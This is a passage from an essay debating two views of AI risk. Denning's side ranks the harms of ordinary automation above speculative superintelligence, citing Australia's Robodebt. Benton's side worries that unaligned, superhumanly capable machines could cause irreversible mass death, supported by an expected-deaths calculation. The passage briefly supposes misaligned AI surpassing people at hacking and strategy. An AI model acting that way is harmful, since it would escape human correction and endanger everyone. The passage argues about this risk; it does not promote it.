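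Denning would answer that machines without human tacit knowledge will not become superintelligent. But a machine would not need to know how a violinist feels to outdo people at research, hacking or strategy, the abilities that worry Benton's side. If Denning is right that alien minds may be impossible to align, he should be more worried about the more capable ones.

The ranking also depends on what "greater" means. Denning may well be right that harm from ordinary automation is more likely, since some of it has already happened. But even a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million deaths on average, and nobody could correct that mistake the way Australia ended Robodebt and paid people back. Denning could reply that a society which had handed its companies and government to machines might no longer have anyone able to correct their mistakes either.
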